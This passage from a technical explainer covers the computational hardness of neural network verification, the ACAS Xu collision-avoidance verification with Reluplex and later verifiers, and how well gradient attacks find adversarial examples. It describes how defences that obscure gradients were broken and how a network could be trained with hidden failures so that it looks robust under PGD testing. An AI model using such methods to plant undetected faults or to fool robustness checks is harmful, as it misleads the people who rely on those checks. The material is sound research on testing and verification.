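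Suppose some complete verifier took polynomial time on average over the noise, whatever network it started from. Anyone could then solve these formulas by building the network, adding noise, running the verifier and stopping it if it took far too long. This would be a fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error, so all of NP would be in BPP, the class of problems that such algorithms solve. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible.

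Soltanalian illustrated the role of the growing margin with small experiments that joined copies of a 32-ReLU network. One set of experiments used the eight contradictory clauses on three variables, and another used eight satisfiable clauses. With noise of 0.042, far above the level in the theorem, a single copy kept the right answer in 69.5% of cases and 128 copies did so in 99.1%. With noise of 0.063, adding copies did not bring the rate to 100%. In a separate calculation, only one copy contained a contradiction, so the margin stayed fixed. The noise at which the bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time fell from about 0.001 for one copy to 0.000008 for 128.

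The theorem has limits, most of which Soltanalian lists. The noise is tiny compared with weights of about 1, and it does not change the allowed inputs or the target. An adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the noisy network still encodes a formula. The result shows that hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. It cannot be used to predict how long a verifier takes on a trained network, and it does not rule out that training produces some property, such as wide margins, that makes the search fast.

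### Matching a given output

Sometimes the specification is a single target output rather than a range. A *generative model* turns a list of n numbers, called a latent vector, into an output such as an image. To restore a damaged photograph, a program may search for a latent vector whose image matches the undamaged parts. This search is called inverting the model.

Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, asked how much time exact inversion needs. NP-hardness alone does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, where n is the number of latent numbers. Such an algorithm would not be polynomial, but with n = 100 it would need only about a thousand steps.

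Their bound assumes the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, under which no algorithm can decide whether formulas with k literals per clause are satisfiable in 2^((1−ε)n) time for all k, however small the positive number ε. Duman Keles and Hegde conclude that for every such ε there are two-layer ReLU networks and targets that no algorithm can invert in that time. For 100 latent numbers and ε = 0.01, 2^((1−ε)n) is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. In the worst case, then, exact inversion is hardly faster than trying every combination of signs.

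Their construction is even simpler than the networks above. In its first version, each latent number is 1 for true or −1 for false. The clause (x0 or x1 or x2) becomes ReLU(−z0 − z1 − z2 − 2), which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds these values, so the output is the number of false clauses, and the target is 0. A second theorem extends the bound to real-valued latent vectors.

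Accepting an output near the target does not make the search much easier. Duman Keles and Hegde obtain the same 2^n bound when distance is the sum of the absolute differences. For Euclidean distance, they prove a weaker bound of 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Duman Keles and Hegde describe earlier work in which a gradient-based method provably inverts a shallow network in polynomial time if its weights are random Gaussian numbers, its layers grow wider towards the output, and the target is one the network can produce.

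A single layer shows why a wide output helps. Wherever the target is positive, the ReLU must be on, and its value gives a linear equation for the inputs. With random weights and no biases, about half the ReLUs are on at any given input, so a layer with well over twice as many ReLUs as inputs usually gives enough equations to solve for the input. The hard network combines its ReLU values into one number, so its output doesn't provide these separate equations. An image model outputs thousands of numbers, which may make it more like the easy case. But its weights are not random, and the later theorems that relax this condition rely on assumptions that are difficult to check.

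### Rounded numbers

The theory so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A proof that no witness exists in exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the network as it actually runs. Rounding also leaves only finitely many inputs, so a search could in principle check them all. But even with eight bits per value, there are 2^24,576 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits.

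*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that REACH remains NP-complete with rounded numbers if the specifications are linear inequalities. When the network is already stored in a fixed number format, the problem is easily shown to be in NP, because a witness is a short string of bits that can be checked by running the network. The problem is still NP-hard because the 3SAT construction needs only the constants 0, 1 and 1/2, which any reasonable format represents exactly, and sums no larger than the number of clauses.

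When numbers are rounded, we may also want to ask about individual bits, such as whether the last bit of an output is 1. *Bit-vector specifications* can express such conditions, which linear inequalities cannot express directly. With these specifications, the problem is also NP-complete for a network already stored in a given format.

The search problem becomes harder when the number format is part of the question, as when an engineer plans to convert a trained network to a format of a certain width. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes a few characters, but every input then has a million bits. A witness can therefore be exponentially longer than the instance, so it no longer counts as short evidence. Alsmann and colleagues show that this version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it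 takes, including all problems in NP.

The algorithm works like addition on paper. It guesses the inputs one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, and stores little more than the carries instead of entire numbers. Floating-point numbers are harder to handle because the computer must align them before adding them, which can require a very long shift. If the exponent has a fixed number of bits, the problem is still PSPACE-complete. Without that limit, it is at least as hard, but its exact complexity is unknown.

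Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness in 2021. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in complexity to the richer specifications, whereas some readers of the 2021 proof had attributed it to rounding. Alsmann and colleagues' own results suggest a combination of causes, since bit-vector specifications don't make the problem harder when the number format is fixed. Whatever the cause, a tester with a finished 32-bit network faces the NP-complete case.

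### Other activation functions

Sälzer and Lange's proof that REACH is in NP covers every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. Wurm's *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (2023) shows that REACH is also NP-hard for every such function with rational coefficients, unless the function is a single straight line.

Curved functions can make the problem even harder. If a unit computes z² and the target is exactly 2, the only witnesses are √2 and −√2, and neither has a finite number of digits. The argument that short witnesses always exist therefore fails. Wurm proves that for polynomials such as z² the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem lies between NP and PSPACE.

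### Questions with fast algorithms

Some questions have fast algorithms even when the number of ReLUs isn't small and fixed. One is whether a network with a single hidden layer ever outputs anything other than zero. The network's output can bend only where a ReLU switches on or off. A program can group the ReLUs that switch along the same boundary and check whether their bends cancel. If all the bends cancel, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and the program checks whether that is zero everywhere. This takes polynomial time, but deciding whether such a network ever outputs anything above zero is NP-hard. With two hidden layers, deciding whether the output is ever nonzero is also NP-hard.

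Another problem is deciding whether a single ReLU layer is *injective*, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. This matters for inversion because a layer's output always determines its input only if the layer is injective. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d. Their algorithm looks for a point at which the ReLUs that are on do not determine the input. At each step it finds a set of at most d + 1 ReLUs, at least one of which must be on at such a point, and tries each in turn. It explores about (d + 1)^d branches, or 7,776 for five inputs, however many ReLUs the layer has. Deeper networks lose this advantage, because the problem is W-hard in the number of inputs when there are two or more ReLU layers followed by an output layer.

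*Input-convex* networks are a more useful exception for testers, but only for checking whether the output can fall *below* a target. All their weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the output is a convex function of the input and any local minimum is also a global one. A tester can therefore solve one linear program that minimises the network's output while requiring each ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least its weighted sum. The tester doesn't have to guess which ReLUs are active, because minimising pushes each value down as far as the ReLU would.

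Finding an input whose output is *above* a target is still hard. Soltanalian mentions an input-convex network that takes one number between 0 and 1 for each node of a graph and adds up the distances between the numbers at the two ends of each edge, computing each distance as ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i). Its maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when we divide the nodes, and finding that number is a classic NP-hard problem. For a triangle the maximum is 2, since two of the three nodes always end up in the same group.

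If designers make a monitor input-convex, it could therefore be easy to check that its output never falls below a safe level, but it might not be easy to check that its output never rises above one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* adds that one version of the Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks of any depth.

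### Trained networks

None of these results shows that trained networks are typically hard to search. The hard networks encode committees, formulas or graphs, and even in the noisy version an adversary chooses the weights before noise is added. The only result above about networks with entirely random weights covers an easy case of inversion. Trained networks are neither adversarial nor random, and a theorem about them would first need a mathematical description of what training produces.

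The bounds also describe how the search time grows, so they are little help in predicting how long the search will take on any single network. An exponent of five or ten may be manageable for a policy with a few hundred ReLUs, particularly if most activation patterns never occur. The practical way to find out is to run a complete verifier and see whether it finishes.

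## An aircraft collision-avoidance policy: exhaustive search on small networks

For some trained policies, a complete verifier can settle the search within seconds. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In 2017, Katz and colleagues often needed hours to answer a single question about one of its networks. In 2026, three verifiers each answered all 186 benchmark questions about the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

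### The policy and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu watches for a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right. The developers originally stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. The prototype replaces the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes.

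Seven numbers describe a situation. The system uses two to select a network: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options). The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

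Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50. It has 5 × 50 weights from the inputs, 5 × 50 × 50 between the layers and 50 × 5 to the outputs, or 13,000 in total. One evaluation therefore takes about 13,000 multiplications, which a computer finishes in far less than a millisecond.

Of the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) activation patterns, at most about 2 × 10^38 can occur, because with only five inputs each layer can cut a region of the input space into at most 2.4 million pieces. The real number is probably much smaller, but solving a linear program for each pattern would still be impractical.

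Testers of earlier collision-avoidance systems had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, since a network could still give wrong outputs between the simulated cases. An even grid of 1.5 million inputs over five dimensions would include only about 17 values per dimension.

They instead wrote down ten properties the networks should have and searched for inputs that violate them. One property is that the network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is about 460 to 550 metres straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at more than 290 metres per second.

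The ranges for distance, angles and speeds form the input specification. The output specification describes the failure with four linear inequalities, which require the score for clear of conflict to be no higher than any of the other four scores. A witness is a situation in which the policy gives bad advice, and a proof that no witness exists covers every situation in those ranges.

### How Reluplex searches

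Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues developed, extends the simplex method for linear programming, which allows some constraints to be violated at first and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, sum).

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. The variables s1 = x and s2 = −x are the weighted sums, and r1 and r2 are the ReLU outputs, so y = r1 + r2. All variables start at 0.

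| Repair | What is still violated |
|---|---|
| none yet | y ≥ 0.5 |
| set y to 0.5 | y = r1 + r2 |
| set r1 to 0.5 | r1 = ReLU(s1) |
| set s1 to 0.5 | s1 = x |
| set x to 0.5 | s2 = −x |
| set s2 to −0.5 | nothing |

The search ends with the witness x = 0.5. It never had to guess whether a ReLU was on or off.

Repairing one ReLU can break another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU, and when the count reaches five it *splits* on that ReLU. It first assumes the ReLU is on, which makes it linear, and continues the search. If this leads to a contradiction, it goes back and assumes the ReLU is off. If every case ends in a contradiction, no witness exists.

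Reluplex also keeps a lower and an upper limit for every variable and tightens them during the search. In the example, x is at least 0, so s2 = −x is never positive. The second ReLU therefore outputs 0 for every allowed input and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often observed that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits made splits on the rest unnecessary.

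The limits also help Reluplex abandon hopeless cases early. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the current assumptions contradict each other, and the algorithm identifies which split is responsible. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three without trying their other cases.

### Ten days of searching

General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. Katz and colleagues gave five solvers eight simple questions, all of which had a witness, and four hours for each. The best, Gurobi, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it had to split on those five but not on the three it answered. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

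The ten safety properties took much longer. Some apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, unsettled for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | proved for 1, witnesses for 35 | 23 hours |
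| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | proved for all 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | proved for all 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | unsettled | – |
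| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | witness | 11 hours |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": strong left | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | proved | 5.5 hours |

In total, Reluplex found 130 proofs and 36 witnesses and left five questions open. The settled questions took about ten days of computing. For property 3, Reluplex needed an average of only 1,240 splits per network, so it must have discarded nearly all activation patterns in large groups.

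The witness for property 8 revealed a real fault, since the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 witnesses for property 2 showed acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

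The proofs concern a single advisory, not a whole flight, so they do not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

Rounding still causes problems for verifiers. An input very close to the boundary can meet the output specification in one program's arithmetic and miss it in another's. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues gave full points for a witness whose output missed the target by at most 0.0001, but did not use such a witness to refute another program's proof.

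### Bounds that rule out many patterns at once

The leading verifiers now use *branch and bound* with *bound propagation*. Bound propagation computes an upper limit on the network's output without finding the exact maximum. If the limit is below the target, no witness exists. Otherwise, the verifier branches, dividing the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one.

For inputs from 0 to 3, the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) has a highest output of 1, at x = 2. A tester might want to know whether its output ever reaches 1.5.

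The crudest method tracks only the range of each ReLU's output. The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at most 2 − 2·0 = 2. This bound is too high to answer the question, because it combines the first ReLU's output at x = 3 with an output of 0 from the second, which occurs only when x ≤ 2.

CROWN, a more precise method, keeps track of how each ReLU depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines. For inputs from 0 to 3, ReLU(x − 1) is never above the line 2x/3, and ReLU(x − 2) is never below the line α(x − 2), where α can be any number between 0 and 1. Therefore

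f(x) ≤ 2x/3 − 2α(x − 2)

With α = 1/3, the right-hand side is 4/3 for every x. The tester therefore knows, without checking any activation pattern, that the network's output can never reach 1.5.

The limit is 2 with α = 0 and 4 with α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore uses gradient steps to adjust α separately for each undecided ReLU. Here gradient search improves a proof instead of finding a witness. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so if the search gets stuck at a poor α, the limit is only less useful.

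If the target is 1.2, the limit of 4/3 is not low enough and the verifier has to branch. Suppose it splits on the second ReLU:

- If the ReLU is off, x is at most 2. On this smaller range, ReLU(x − 1) is never above the line x/2, so f(x) is at most 1.
- If the ReLU is on, x is at least 2. The first ReLU must then be on as well, and f(x) = 3 − x, which is at most 1.

Both limits are below 1.2, so no witness exists. The verifier never had to split on the first ReLU.

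If the verifier has decided 30 of a network's 300 ReLUs, the resulting case still contains up to 2^270 activation patterns, and a single low enough limit excludes them all. Computing the limit mostly requires multiplying matrices, as in an ordinary run of the network, so a graphics processor can work on many cases in parallel. α,β-CROWN also tightens the limits by including the assumptions from earlier splits in the calculation (the β in its name) and by adding further inequalities.

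Verifiers can also branch by cutting the input ranges into smaller boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does this on small problems and splits on ReLUs in larger networks. Cutting the ranges suits a policy with five inputs but is impractical for an image with thousands, since halving every range once gives 2^3,072 boxes for a small colour photograph.

The ACAS Xu results show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, the minimal entry in the 2026 contest, computes bounds much like those of α,β-CROWN but never branches. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the three best verifiers proved all 139.

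### The contests of 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won the yearly verification contest in both years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven verifiers, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. That year the winning team had added a method for discarding parts of a case that cannot contain a witness. By the team's own account, it reduced the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

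In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions in the main track correctly. Vibecheck answered 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all had perfect scores on ACAS Xu. They settled the five questions that Reluplex had left open, along with 15 that Katz and colleagues had not asked. The first 45 published running times appear to be for property 1, one for each of the 45 networks. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each proof, while Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks where it could prove the property. PyRAT's newer hardware, which included a graphics processor, accounts for part of this difference.

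The overall shares depend on the choice of questions, so the results for individual benchmarks are more informative. Nearly a third of the main track's questions came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN answered every question in it. Without that benchmark, the winner's share falls from 94% to 91%.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
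|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

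These shares are not estimates for typical networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and removed questions that a simple bound could answer, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

Another entry, ACT, finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. These proofs may be correct, but the contest offers little way to check them. The proposers had removed the images for which a gradient search found a witness, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose false proofs. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

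### Quick attacks and full searches

A verifier can find a witness through a quick attack, such as a gradient search from several starting points, or during the full search. The contest's result tables count both kinds together, but the simpler entries give some idea of what quick attacks can do. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple's gradient search found 38 of the 47 witnesses, and SobolBox, which does not use the network's weights, found 42.

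The running times suggest that α,β-CROWN also found at least some of its witnesses by a quick attack. Six of the ACAS Xu questions numbered 45 to 54 have a witness, and α,β-CROWN answered each of them in less than half a second. It took more than two seconds to prove that each of the other four has none. SuperSimple found only three of the six witnesses, so the quality of a quick attack still matters.

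Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 85% as many witnesses as the winner. But about two thirds of its witnesses came from the sentence classifiers, where its gradient search found every witness that the winner did. On SoundnessBench, where the designers had hidden witnesses from gradient search, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none. PyRAT, which had a perfect score on ACAS Xu, found seven. NeuralSAT found 13, and the organisers marked eight of its other answers as incorrect.

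The success rate of a quick attack therefore depends on where the questions come from. A gradient search finds most witnesses if nobody has tried to hide them, but a tester who suspects a deliberately hidden failure should expect the search to succeed much less often.

### Why the search succeeds here, and where it stops

The ACAS Xu networks are easy to search because a few splits fix most of their ReLUs as on or off. The networks that encode logic formulas lack this property. In the one-hidden-layer construction for 3SAT, the two ReLUs for each variable have a combined output of at most 1/2. Replacing each ReLU with a straight-line upper bound makes their sum exactly 1/2 for every input, so before any split, the upper bound on the network's output equals the target whether or not the formula has a solution. This bound cannot drop below the target until the verifier has decided at least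 two variables in the same clause. For a hard formula, the verifier may have to make that many decisions in a huge number of cases.

A larger input region can also make the search take longer. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs to an ACAS Xu network and asked whether changing each number in an input by at most δ could change the advisory. For one of the inputs, no such change could alter the advisory at any δ they tried, but proving this took longer as δ increased.

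| Largest change δ | Time to prove that the advisory stays the same |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 4 minutes |
| 0.05 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours |

Ruling out a change ten times as large took more than 2,000 times as long. More ReLUs can switch inside a larger region. Property 7, which Reluplex failed to settle, covered the full range of all five inputs.

This also helps explain why the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow a change to just one pixel, which probably leaves few ReLUs undecided, while the transformer questions allow a small change to every pixel. Transformers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines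 enclose such products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU.

Verifiers can check a small controller over every state within fixed limits. In one benchmark from the 2026 contest, they had to decide whether networks that certify a controller's safety are correct for all states within those limits. The tasks had two to six state variables. Three verifiers answered all 12 questions. SuperSimple found all six witnesses but could not prove any of the six correct networks correct. An engineer with a policy this small therefore has little reason to rely on testing alone.

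Frontier language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network and 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts now, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion. These models are transformers, as are the vision transformers in the contest, but those have only two or three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

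The sentence classifiers in the contest do not narrow this gap. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies the list. The verifier examines only the small network, over a box of lists around variants of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording whose list falls outside the box.

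## Image classifiers: how close gradient search comes to exhaustive search

When researchers ran gradient search and an exact solver on the same small image classifiers, gradient search found most of the witnesses that the solver found, but tended to miss those only just inside the allowed region. On larger classifiers, researchers usually have only gradient search, which has sometimes failed because the search itself was flawed.

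The usual task is to take an image that the classifier labels correctly and find a slight change to the pixels that alters the label. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*. In one example from Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a network correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change that people can hardly see, it labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

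Finding an adversarial example for an image classifier is a form of REACH. The input specification allows each pixel value to differ from the original by at most a small ε, and the output specification requires some wrong label to score at least as high as the right one. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that this restricted form is still NP-complete for ReLU classifiers.

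### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses a *loss*, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

Here x_t is the image after t steps, ∇L is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit.

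1. Start from a random image in the allowed region.
2. Run the network and compute all the derivatives. One backward pass through the network does this, at roughly the cost of another run or two.
3. Raise each pixel value by α if its derivative is positive, and lower it by α if the derivative is negative.
4. Apply the projection.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a set number of steps start again from another random image.

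Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel was originally 0.500, and ε is 8/255, or 0.031. The pixel may then take values from 0.469 to 0.531. If it now stands at 0.525 and the search raises it by 0.008, the projection brings it back from 0.533 to 0.531. (The search climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

PGD works well on images because they have so many inputs. Suppose the tester is searching near a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs and watching the lead of a wrong label over the right one, and the derivatives of this lead have an average size of 0.01. Changing one input by 8/255 moves the lead by only 0.0003. But the derivatives indicate which way to change every input, so the effects add up to

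3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If the direction of each change were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the lead would typically move by less than 0.02. Random testing is therefore a very poor substitute for PGD here.

The sum assumes that the network is nearly linear throughout the region, so its derivatives stay about the same. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with the argument that adversarial examples exist because networks behave largely linearly. The network that encodes a 3SAT formula is quite different because each variable's contribution changes direction in the middle of its range.

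To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The final losses fell in a narrow range, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the region. So the loss seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, and the search only has to reach one of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher peaks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, and 100,000 starts could easily miss a peak that few starting points lead to.

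### Counting the misses

The only way to count what a gradient search misses is to solve the same problem exactly. The comparisons below date from 2017 to 2023, and most of the networks they used were tiny even for their time.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 ReLUs. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they searched for the smallest change to the image that makes the classifier output that digit. A gradient attack first found a change for each of these 90 pairs. Reluplex, the verifier from the aircraft case, then narrowed the true minimum to within 0.001.

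Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 questions. On those, the largest pixel change the attack needed averaged 0.042, compared with a proven minimum of 0.038. The attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many cases the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack found. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest witness. Random first steps did little to help. A small first step towards the minimum did help, but a tester would need to have already found the minimum to take it.

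Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted images instead of measuring distances. They described the ReLUs with linear inequalities and gave the result to a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU that could switch inside the allowed region also needed a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. In one digit classifier, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs needed this variable. For every image in the test set, the solver determined whether an allowed change could make this network misclassify it, taking 3.5 seconds per image on average.

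The table covers four networks of this design, each trained to resist changes of a different size. We calculated the last column from the others, leaving out images that the network misclassified before any change.

| Largest change ε | Wrong before any change | Wrong after PGD | Wrong after exact search | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
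| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The small difference between 4.11% and 4.38% means that PGD missed about one in nine of the images it could have made the network misclassify. The results for colour photographs were similar. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs and a limit of 8/255, PGD missed about 18% of the vulnerable images that the solver found, though that network misclassified 73% of the unaltered images.

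Tjeng and colleagues also examined when PGD fails to find a witness. With one random start per image, it nearly always succeeded when the nearest witness was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. If the nearest witness is barely inside the allowed region, probably few starting points lead the climb to a witness. More restarts would presumably recover some of the misses.

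Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could therefore train a network to have as many witnesses as possible just inside the limit. The network would appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it wasn't. The planted witnesses in the verification contest are hard to find for a similar reason. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), 22 of the benchmark's 26 networks have at least seven planted witnesses that strong attacks miss, and these tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

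Marro and Lombardi made the largest comparison. They trained nine small networks on digits and nine on colour photographs, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, and used about 2,250 images of each kind. For each image, they took the nearest adversarial example found by any of seven attacks, one of which only added random noise. They then computed the true minimum distance with the solver built by Tjeng and colleagues.

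The pool's distance was on average 4.1% above the minimum for digits and 2.2% above it for photographs. A straight line predicted the true distance from the pool's distance almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), so the excess can be corrected for. The full experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on a single processor core. The same attacks with faster settings took eight hours on one desktop computer and were about as accurate.

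These figures may slightly overstate the attacks' performance. Marro and Lombardi excluded the images on which the solver did not reach an exact answer (12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs), and those may be harder for attacks too. The networks were also weak, classifying only 48% to 56% of the photographs correctly with ordinary training.

If several good attacks with a limit of 0.1 fail to change the label on a small network that nobody has designed to mislead the search, there is probably no adversarial example within 0.05, though there could well be one at 0.099.

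For larger networks, testers often have to compare attacks with an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports such a comparison. PGD does not break some of the images that the verifier cannot prove safe, and the experiment cannot show whether PGD missed a successful attack on them or the verifier missed a proof.

### Uninformative gradients

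Gradient search depends on derivatives that show how to change the input to get closer to the specified output. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, whose developers claimed they withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the derivatives uninformative. Using better searches, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly.

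One defence, *thermometer encoding*, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. Because most small changes to a pixel leave its code the same, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the network is as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards and replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation only when computing derivatives. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

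Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so the derivatives from one run were misleading for the next. Attackers overcame this by averaging the derivatives over many random draws. The developers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the better attack |
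|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |

In all four cases, the first column mostly measured how well the search worked, since the witnesses already existed and the networks were the same in both columns.

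Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a search is failing for this reason. For example, random sampling may find witnesses that gradient search misses, or raising ε may not lead to more successes. The most useful check is to remove the limit on changes. The attacker could then swap the image for one from another class, so every classifier must fail, and a search that does not succeed every time needs fixing.

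Such failures continued after 2018. In his undated talk, apparently from around 2024, Carlini describes a defence published at a top computer security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When he ran the developers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he used, a clear sign that the attack was not working. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

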